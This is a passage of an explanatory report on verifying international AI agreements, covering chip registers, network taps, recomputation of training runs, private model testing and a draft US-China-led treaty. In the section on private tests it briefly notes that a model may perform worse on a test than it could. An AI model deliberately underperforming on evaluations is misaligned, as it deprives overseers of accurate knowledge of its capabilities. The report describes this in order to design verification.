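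The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how large an omission can be. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme that violated it. Western governments suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's real size only after one of its leading scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

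## Checking AI chips and training runs between two states

An AI agreement that relied only on declarations would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, because a training run happens inside a building and produces nothing a satellite can photograph.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For each run, they declare where and when it took place and how many chips and how much total computing it used. The agreement bans nothing, so a state can break it only by leaving out a run or understating its size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of training. It would need the same checks, since nobody can enforce a limit on runs they don't know about.

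Each state is the prover for its own declarations and the verifier for the other's. The verifier has to find the prover's chips and then work out what they are doing. It may also want to test the models the declared runs produce.

### Finding data centres and chips

Both states can begin with satellite images, which easily identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment and electrical substation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, concludes that such monitoring can reveal the broad pattern of a country's investment in computing and makes it harder to leave a site off a declaration. But the images don't show how many chips a building holds, and a state could hide a smaller cluster in an old factory.

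Electricity use helps inspectors estimate the number of chips. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.5 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory. The prover's government may also control the grid's records, and a hidden site could have its own generators or share a grid connection with a smelter.

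Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so the two states could register every chip when it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre. The register would miss chips sold before it began and chips that smugglers diverted. It would also need both countries' factories to take part. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best American chip that China may buy is Nvidia's H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China builds up its own production. American sales records will therefore become less and less useful to Washington for estimating how many chips China has.

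Even honestly kept records leave a gap, as they do for nuclear material. If a country has 2 million chips and cannot account for 0.5 per cent of them because they were broken, scrapped or lost, the verifier cannot tell from the records whether those 10,000 chips are in a landfill or a secret data centre. Harack and colleagues also point out that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a register that left them out would have another gap.

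Inspectors can count chips in person. Suppose the host state declares 100,000 chips at a data centre but has moved 10,000 of them elsewhere and replaced them with dummies. Inspectors who test 30 at random have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. The host could move chips after an inspection, so inspectors would need to return or seal the servers. They can also only count chips at sites they know about.

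### What a hidden cluster could train

A hidden cluster matters more the faster it could reach the threshold. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and need 289 days to reach 10²⁶.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
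| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁶ | 29 days |

On these assumptions, the verifier can mostly ignore 1,000 hidden chips. A cluster of 100,000 could finish a run within a month, but it would be hard to hide. The middle case is the most difficult, because its 15-megawatt load would be modest for an industrial site. If the verifier has a 5 per cent chance of finding the cluster each month, it has about a 39 per cent chance of finding it before the run ends. The verifier could still prove a violation afterwards, but by then the prover would have the model and could copy it.

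The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the 10,000 chips would need only 29 days. Chips five times as fast would divide every time in the table by five, so a treaty should count computing power and not just chips.

Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers will learn to train a model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The 10,000 chips could then sit in 20 buildings that each draw 0.75 megawatts, and the verifier would have to look for small sites as well as large ones.

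The other is rapid progress in training methods. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then after a little over three years a run of 10²⁵ operations could produce a model that had once needed 10²⁶. The state would not have to declare that run unless the two governments had lowered the threshold.

### Recording what declared chips do

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it needs to know whether they are doing what the prover says. The prover might say that a declared data centre is answering users' questions while using it to train a new model. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to check this that engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and presents the design as a working draft for others to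 criticise.

The design divides the chips into units that can communicate with the outside only through certain fibre-optic cables. The verifier attaches network taps, which copy passing traffic, to those cables. Companies already use these taps for other purposes. Frankfurt's stock exchange, for example, has used 60 of them to record its network traffic.

The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the data would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. Only the hashes leave the building, while the prover keeps the data and lists what each stretch of traffic was, such as a chatbot's reply or a file download.

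The prover will worry that the verifier's tap is sending out more than hashes. A simple glass splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap emits, and the prover checks it against hashes calculated from its own records. The prover's equipment then retransmits the signal at altered times, so that the tap cannot hide a message in the timing. The verifier gets a copy of this second signal to check that the prover has not changed the hashes.

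Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The prover feeds the data into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one the prover trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks that the data match the hash, repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded one. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict needs to contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

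In Cankaya's design, the two states never have to trust the same chip. Both sides need to inspect only parts without computing logic, such as the glass splitters and the walls. Cankaya thinks a chip that both sides could trust is out of reach, because no accepted method can prove that an electronic device has no hidden flaw. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the layout. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices.

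### Why a secret run would have to cross the taps

For chips that answer users' questions, a unit could be as small as a few hundred chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 300 chips would need 26 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. To finish sooner, a secret run would have to spread over many units, which would have to exchange model updates through the tapped cables.

The prover might try to send the updates another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and deliberate noise could hold these hidden channels below one kilobit per second much more easily than they could eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending 100 billion numbers of 16 bits each would take about 50 years. Even if the prover compressed the updates a thousandfold, a single exchange would take more than two weeks.

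However, the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second, enough to smuggle out answers from a finished model. The taps therefore protect better against secret training than against secret use.

Declared training clusters are harder to monitor. Because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly during a run, the unit may need to be as large as the whole cluster, and the taps would then miss everything the chips send one another. The alternative is to tap the much faster links inside the cluster, but engineers do not yet know whether they can do this quickly and at a reasonable cost. This is a serious gap for an agreement on training runs, because a prover could declare a run just under the threshold and then continue past it.

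### Recomputing a sample

The verifier can check a random sample of the work instead of all of it, because it needs to catch cheating only once. If 1 per cent of the work is not what the prover says it is, 300 random samples have a 95 per cent chance of including some of it. Cankaya stresses that this holds for a data centre of any size.

But a treaty concerned with runs of a fixed size still needs more samples as the number of chips grows. A country with 1 million chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year, and a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would be 0.8 per cent of that. A yearly sample of 300 pieces of work, chosen in proportion to the computing they used, would have a 91 per cent chance of including the secret run. With 10 million chips, the chance would fall to 21 per cent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 samples to bring it back to 91 per cent, which would still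 be a small number for an automated system.

Recomputation works best if the same calculation always gives the same answer, but on AI chips it sometimes doesn't. The chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds 100, it gets 101.

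*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions exactly. The prover has to record the type of chip, the model, the software, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests each chip handled at once. Only the last normally changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a small model with about 4 billion parameters, using software not built for speed.

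Training takes much more effort to repeat. The computers in the sealed room would have to start from a saved copy of the model, run the next stretch of training on the same data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the original run used 50,000 chips and the prover saved a copy every hour, repeating one hour of it on 50 similar chips would take about six weeks. Repeating a single ten-second step would take less than three hours, but the prover would need to have saved a copy just before that step.

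Some recomputations will fail for innocent reasons, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a chip's memory. If the verifier checks 10,000 samples a day and one in a million fails by accident, it will get a false alarm about every 100 days. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. He also warns that a prover could cheat with little risk if it could blame every failure on a fault. The two states would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, but the draft leaves that procedure for others to design.

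*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related scheme in which either the prover recomputes the work inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier recomputes it inside one the prover controls. The recomputed output doesn't have to match the recorded output perfectly. The more accurately a permitted computation predicts the recorded output, the less information from secret work that output can carry.

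A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data used. This would remove the need for a sealed room, but it is slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a single processor took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving 3,000 such passes would take 100 of these processors about seven hours, and the largest models would take longer.

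### What the taps would cost and what they leave out

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) estimates the upfront cost of tapping a data centre's outside links at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's own cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. This estimate excludes the sealed rooms, the guards and any taps on internal links. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the whole system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

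The engineering is at an early stage. Amodo Design, a hardware firm building prototypes, has divided the work into 17 parts. According to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source test version of the tap, the firm reported that four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

The design also does nothing to find secret data centres. A reader of the paper's version on the forum LessWrong, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objected that the system fails if a government can build data centres unknown to the verifier. The reply accepted the point, treated it as a separate problem and suggested that the solutions are more political than technical. Taps could even push a state that wanted to cheat towards undeclared sites, as inspections of declared plants can.

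### Private tests in a neutral data centre

Recomputation can show that a prover ran the model it declared. The verifier may also want to know what that model can do, such as whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. But the prover will not hand over a model that may be worth billions of dollars, and the verifier will keep its test questions secret because the prover could train the model to do badly on them.

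Harack and colleagues propose running the verifier's tests on the prover's model in a neutral data centre that both states build, maintain and guard. First, the prover's own data centre produces a cryptographic commitment to the model, a short string that fixes what the model was without revealing it, like the hashes in Cankaya's design. The prover then sends the encrypted model to the neutral centre, and the verifier sends its secret tests. Computers there confirm that the model matches the commitment, run the tests and release only the agreed result.

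Suppose the verifier sends 500 questions about biological weapons, and the two states have agreed to reveal only whether the model answers more than 60 per cent correctly. The verifier learns only that result, and the prover never sees the questions. The same centre could check other committed material, such as a training run's code and data, against the treaty's rules.

The report describes two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses confidential computing, a set of features that some leading AI chips already offer, which let a chip process private data and prove which program it ran. A treaty could start to use these features fairly soon, but both governments would have to trust the company that made the chip. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would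 rely on commercial suppliers to resist state attacks.

The other way is to put verification devices in the network, much as Cankaya does. These devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two states could make together or inspect more easily. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. But they say the difficulty and cost of committing to all of a data centre's traffic are still unclear.

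The two proposals differ most in where confidential data go. In Cankaya's design, the data never leave the prover's building, even in encrypted form. But if each country had 40 monitored data centres, the two would need 80 sealed rooms, and a leak from any one of them could expose valuable models. A neutral data centre would be a single place to guard, but it would hold the most sensitive models of two rivals, which makes the usual trade-off between transparency and security especially difficult. Cankaya mentions that rooms could be shared if the two governments agreed on a secure way to move the data.

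Under either arrangement, tests can still underestimate the prover's capabilities. A model may perform worse on a test than it could, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that it remains difficult to evaluate what the most advanced models can do. The prover could also commit to a weaker model and keep a stronger one in an undeclared data centre.

### Which parts exist, and how they combine

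Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing with what existed in 2025, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Some of the components needed are much further developed than others.

| Component | What exists | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for data centres | Satellites and intelligence services | A way to find small or disguised sites |
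| Chip counts | Inspection methods from other treaties | A register that covers both countries' factories |
| Confidential computing | Features in some leading chips | Resistance to attacks by governments |
| Network taps | Commercial devices | A version that both states have tested, and proof that it works on fast internal links |
| Exact recomputation | A demonstration on a small model | Large models, training runs and more speed |
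| Neutral data centre | A proposal | Construction, security and agreed procedures |

Because every verification method has weaknesses, most researchers want to use several at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Shih and colleagues sort the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say the methods vary in maturity. Inspections and audits fit most naturally under oversight, mathematical proofs about a computation under proof, and network taps under infrastructure.

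Insiders could help where the technical checks are weakest. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might reveal it. Harack and colleagues say states could set up personnel-based checks comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Whistleblowers would also face much greater danger in some countries than in others, so these checks might not work equally well in both states.

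Extra layers of verification help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. But if all three depend on the same list of declared sites, all three will miss a training run at an undeclared site. Adding checks also increases the number of false alarms, as adding parties does.

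There is some disagreement about how detailed the evidence needs to be. Cankaya wants a record that can identify every piece of work, because governments could then use the same system to check many rules. A reader on LessWrong replied that an early system needs only enough information to raise a warning, and would rely more on rough measurements that distinguish training from other work. The rougher approach may be enough at first for an agreement that only requires states to declare large runs, but it would be less useful for a rule about what models may do.

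### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced resembles the agreement in this example. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Afterward, China announced that the two countries would begin an official dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement.

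Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first session on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis.

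Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. But by mid-November the public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during an accident, but it does not help either side detect an incident that the other would prefer to hide.

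Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details of them. Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The pledge to keep humans in charge of major military decisions came from the same meeting.

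None of the announced measures includes verification, such as declarations of chips or training runs, inspections or shared monitoring equipment. The pledge on military AI would also be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. An outsider would have to know how officers reached a decision inside a secret command system, and could hardly tell whether a person had weighed the decision or merely approved what the software proposed.

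In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions give Chinese companies more reason to use domestic chips, which would make a shared register more necessary and harder to negotiate.

Some researchers want the two governments to prepare for verification before agreeing on any limits. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to develop verification measures with China, along with guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The two sides could test a tap or a chip count at one ordinary data centre in each country without revealing much about their best models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were the main unresolved issue.

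## Extending AI checks to more states

An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out governments that control key parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Two or three companies, most of them South Korean, dominate the memory that AI chips use. These details come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full draft treaty. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would therefore be natural early additions, along with countries that host large data centres.

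Chipmakers would add their factory records to the chip register, so the United States and China would rely less on guesses from trade data. With host countries included, a company couldn't avoid declaring a run at home by renting chips abroad. Taiwan could hardly sign as a state, since China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan isn't in the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

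The number of governments that must take part depends on where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, makes verification easier because fewer governments need to take part. The countries left without chips may object to this.

Most other states have few large clusters, but a strict treaty would still affect them. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, so a university could own a cluster that the draft covers. A state with a few such clusters might send a short list of them and accept an occasional visit, much as states with little nuclear material do under the IAEA's revised small quantities protocol.

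| Who joins | What they add | What the parties share | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and large hosts | Factory records and more sites to inspect | A chip register and the results of recomputation | Estimates of exports and foreign rentals |
| Most other states | Many short declarations | Inspectors, a budget and technical help | Most visits by one state to another |

### One recomputation for everyone

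Two states can check declared work by repeating a random sample of it in a sealed room or a neutral data centre. If 20 states each repeated their own 1 per cent, they would use 20 per cent as much computing as the original work, or the output of 200,000 chips in a country with 1 million. Their samples would together cover about 18 per cent of the work, which is usually far more than the states need. If they drew one 1 per cent sample together instead, they would use the output of only 10,000 chips, and all 20 would get the same result.

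All 20 states must trust the random draw that selects which work to repeat. Each state could choose a secret number and publish its hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. After every hash is public, the states reveal their numbers, and the total determines the selection. If even one state chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, nobody could have predicted the total.

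However, the last state to reveal its number can calculate the result first and withhold the number if it dislikes the sample. Suppose a sample has a 5 per cent chance of missing a violation. A state that can choose between two draws raises that chance to nearly 10 per cent. Five states that reveal last and work together can choose among 32 draws, which raises it to about 81 per cent. The agreement would have to treat withholding a number as a violation.

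The states must also trust the computers that run the checks. The two-state design described earlier uses three computer clusters from different suppliers and releases a verdict only if they agree. If each of the 20 states installed a cluster, every cluster would repeat the sample and the overhead would return to 20 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for three clusters. A state without its own cluster is protected if it trusts the maker of any one of them, because one cluster that has not been rigged is enough to expose a mismatch. But a rigged cluster could also block every verdict by disagreeing.

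Checks built into the AI chips themselves would be harder to share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach, and most states would have to rely on chips designed in the United States or China. Harack and colleagues explain that to confirm such a chip had no hidden flaw, other states would have to watch the companies that design and make it, and those companies guard their methods closely. They would presumably be even less willing to admit observers from 20 governments than from one. The simpler network devices described earlier would avoid most of this problem.

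*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least developed. It cites an estimate that counters inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough data centres. It recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. This is a sensible standard for a large treaty, because inspectors could recognise a broken seal without understanding the chip behind it.

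### Keys held by several states

Some proposals would require a chip to check for a licence, which is a digital message, before running at full speed. In one version that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Several states could hold the keys that produce the licence, so that no large training run could start without their approval.

If every holder must approve a licence, any one of them can block it, either deliberately or by failing to respond because of a power cut, a cyberattack or a change of government. If each is available 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, two holders can approve a licence 98 per cent of the time, but 20 can do so only 82 per cent. Harack and colleagues add that every place where a state keeps a key becomes a weak point. Destroying one key would stop all future licences.

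A threshold scheme lets some of the holders recover the key without the others. In the basic method, called secret sharing, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each state holding a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two states can find the key together. One state alone learns nothing about the key, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A more complicated curve raises the number of states required.

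| Approvals needed from 20 holders | Holders who can block | Approval possible if each is available 99% of the time | Approval possible if each is available 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 82% | 12% |
| 14 | 7 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Lower thresholds make approval more reliable but collusion easier. With a threshold of 14, any 14 states could license an ally's forbidden run without telling the other six. Under simple secret sharing, they would also recover the whole key and could keep issuing licences. Better protocols let the holders sign together without assembling the key, but 14 colluding states could still sign whatever they liked. The rules could require the United States and China to be among the 14, which would protect those two from collusion by the rest and give each a veto.

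Seven states could also abuse their power to refuse by not renewing the licences for one country's chips because of an unrelated trade dispute. Ansari thinks many states would not accept one authority being able to disable their chips remotely, and notes that nobody has produced a detailed design for sharing this power among several countries.

Ansari calls shared control of training runs "speculative" because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens when a holder does not answer. Longer licences would help, since a month-long licence would stay valid through a few days without an answer. But on the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a state that broke the agreement just after a renewal could finish a run that large before its licence expired.

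### Proofs that anyone can check

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the shared machine, because the prover could publish one proof that 190 governments could check as easily as two could.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce. In the demonstration mentioned earlier, a processor took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If the pass covered about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the computation itself would take roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, depending on the processor. The proof would then have taken roughly 2,000 to 6,000 times as long as the computation.

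Even at the lower figure, proving a whole run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 1 million chips for about 16 years if training had the same overhead. A proof would take less computing than letting every government repeat the run only if there were more than 2,000 governments. For now its main advantage is secrecy, which might justify the extra computing for a few small but important computations. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs were impractical at scale, but thought rapid progress could make them the best method for many questions about AI.

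### Fewer outsiders to watch

Each new party makes the system more complicated, but it also leaves one fewer state to watch from outside. In a world of 192 states, a two-party agreement leaves 190 outsiders. If each outsider costs the same to watch and the parties split the bill equally, each party pays for watching 95 states. With 20 parties, each pays for fewer than nine, and with 100 parties, for less than one. Inspecting a member may cost more than watching an outsider by satellite, but it provides better evidence, and the member helps to pay.

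The number of outsiders matters less than how many chips each one has. Suppose outsiders have 200,000 chips altogether. A single country that had them all could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If 100 countries had 2,000 each, any one of them would need about four years.

MIRI, the non-profit where Scher and colleagues work, describes other ways outsiders could weaken an agreement. A member could secretly move forbidden research to a country without inspectors. Researchers could move there too, and since few people can advance the best models, even a small number might matter. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those that pay for compliance, which would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. The cost of monitoring outsiders would especially discourage small states from joining early, when there are few members to share it.

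MIRI proposes encouraging countries to join by offering members supervised computing for approved uses and help with costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and to members' markets for AI services, and their existing chips would gradually wear out.

However, chips would wear out too slowly to offset better training methods. If a country lost a fifth of its chips each year, it would have 41 per cent of them left after four years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year. At that rate, each remaining chip could do the work of 81 original ones, so the country could do about 33 times as much as before. Their draft therefore restricts both chips and research into training methods, although the research is much harder to monitor because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

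### How soon others would catch up

Scher and colleagues argue that an American halt might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries halted without wider enforcement, they expect that the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". This is one of their main reasons for wanting a global agreement.

The evidence cited for the two years is a 2025 index that scores AI models. Such an index can show how far behind a developer is, but not how fast it would advance if the leaders stopped. Followers benefit from the leaders' published research, and many buy their chips from the same suppliers.

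A simple calculation gives a partial test. It assumes that the best model at the time of the halt took 10²⁷ operations to train and that outsiders' chips run at the speed used earlier. An outsider with too few chips to finish training within a year waits until better methods shorten the run to one year. If methods don't improve, it starts immediately and trains for longer.

| Outsider's chips | Years to match the model if methods improve threefold a year | If they improve half as fast | If they do not improve |
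|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Half as fast" here means making one year's progress in two years. On these assumptions, two years is about right for a country with 26,000 chips and steady access to better methods. The claim is plausible, but it depends heavily on who the next developer is and what it can still buy.

The estimated time for an outsider to catch up could easily be too long. Developers have published the parameters of many powerful models, and an outsider could download one and improve it with far less computing than it took to train. AI systems that help with research would shorten that time further. But an outsider that matched the old leaders would still be short of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long the rest would take.

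MIRI's article on outsiders says that a country short of chips would need "many years" of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. This is consistent with the two-year estimate because the article assumes that the coalition controls the chip supply, while the estimate assumes no enforcement outside the two countries. Adding Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore lengthen a halt far more than adding three states chosen at random.

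### A coalition run by two states

The draft treaty invites every state to join but gives control to an executive council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. They must agree on every decision, and either can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the system day to day. The council appoints the technical body's head for four years and can dismiss them. It can also admit new council members but does not have to.

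The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, whichever country the site is in. Within 120 days, each state must move its covered clusters into declared facilities or declare the facilities that already house them. The technical body then tracks new chips from the factory and coordinates the recomputation of declared work, so the parties don't each have to repeat it.

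Any party can ask for a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a three-quarters vote can stop an inspection. Their draft instead requires the council's consensus to start one, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. If the council did agree, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

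The technical body therefore adds little authority to checks between the two leading states. Like the commissions in treaties between Washington and Moscow, the council can settle a dispute only if both sides want to. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries' intelligence services continue their work and giving them everything the technical body learns. Other members don't have the same right, so a government in Africa or South America would send its chip register to two foreign powers without automatically receiving theirs.

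Members also have less say than in the big treaties of the past, because the council can amend the agreement without their votes. A state that leaves must give a year's notice and hand over its covered chips or make them unusable. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the equipment involved. The council reviews such an attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

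Scher and colleagues reply that the structure reflects where power already lies, that a small council can act quickly, and that members would benefit from a halt no other arrangement could enforce. The council members pay the regular budget, so poorer states do not have to. But this makes the technical body even more dependent on two governments than the IAEA is, and both governments have recently paid the IAEA late.

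The treaty's proponents do not expect anyone to sign it soon. They outline a gradual path in which the United States and China start with declarations and research into verification, then notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their data centres. Other countries could later join using the same reporting forms. The United States and China would then negotiate limits and test the checks on each other before the full treaty took effect.

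Rivals have worked together against a common danger before, as the Soviet Union and the Western Allies did in the Second World War. MIRI's *The Coalition* cites this example and argues that superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were. But those allies had already come under attack, and they did not have to open their most valuable laboratories to each other. The comparison helps only if governments come to see the danger in the same way.

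### A new inspectorate or checks on regulators

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international body over a coalition run by two powers. They would model its institutions on the chemical weapons organisation, partly because it has experience dealing with industry, and its technical system on the test-ban network. A global monitoring network would do most of the work, collecting data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any data companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely and go elsewhere when the data looked odd or a member asked.

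Their most original idea is that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. They argue that states do not request these inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. That can explain only part of the problem, because no member has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an automatic trigger would also remove states' fear of embarrassing themselves with a false accusation.

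The trigger would need to be very accurate. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 workloads that their owners say are not training, and 20 of them secretly are. If the software is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds, it catches 19 of the 20 but also raises 49 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of the automatic inspections would find nothing. Ansari found no published study of false alarms from power data alone. An automatic rule also cannot get inspectors into a site if the host refuses to admit them.

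Chennery and colleagues, who studied the same treaty dataset, would start with governments overseeing AI laboratories and prepare for an inspectorate in the meantime. Government oversight could start sooner because each government already has authority over the companies on its territory.

An international body could build on such national oversight by checking the regulators instead of every site. Harack and colleagues compare this with civil aviation, shipping and finance, where international bodies assess whether countries apply common standards. States can also send experts to review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules on money laundering. If 50 countries each had 40 relevant data centres, the body would assess 50 regulators instead of 2,000 sites. It could also visit two sites in each country, or 100 in all, to check whether the regulators' reports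 were accurate.

Checking regulators works well when the likely violator is a company that the government wants to catch, but badly when it is the government itself, because a regulator cannot be expected to report its own military. Harack and colleagues expect states to prefer checks on regulators for themselves and direct inspection for others. A treaty could reasonably rely on regulators for ordinary commercial data centres and keep direct inspection for the few countries able to train the most powerful models.

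Some researchers have proposed that middle powers start a coalition without either superpower. It would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries that stayed out, and increase the penalties for those that came closer to superintelligence. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could give it leverage over the supply of chips. But the United States and China already have large stocks of chips, China is building its own supply chain, and several of the middle powers depend on American protection. The coalition could verify its own members' compliance fairly easily, but it would have no right to inspect the United States or China, the two countries that worry it most.

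### IAEA tools that could be used for AI

An AI inspectorate could adapt some of its methods from existing ones. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart for each. The paper discusses three in detail.

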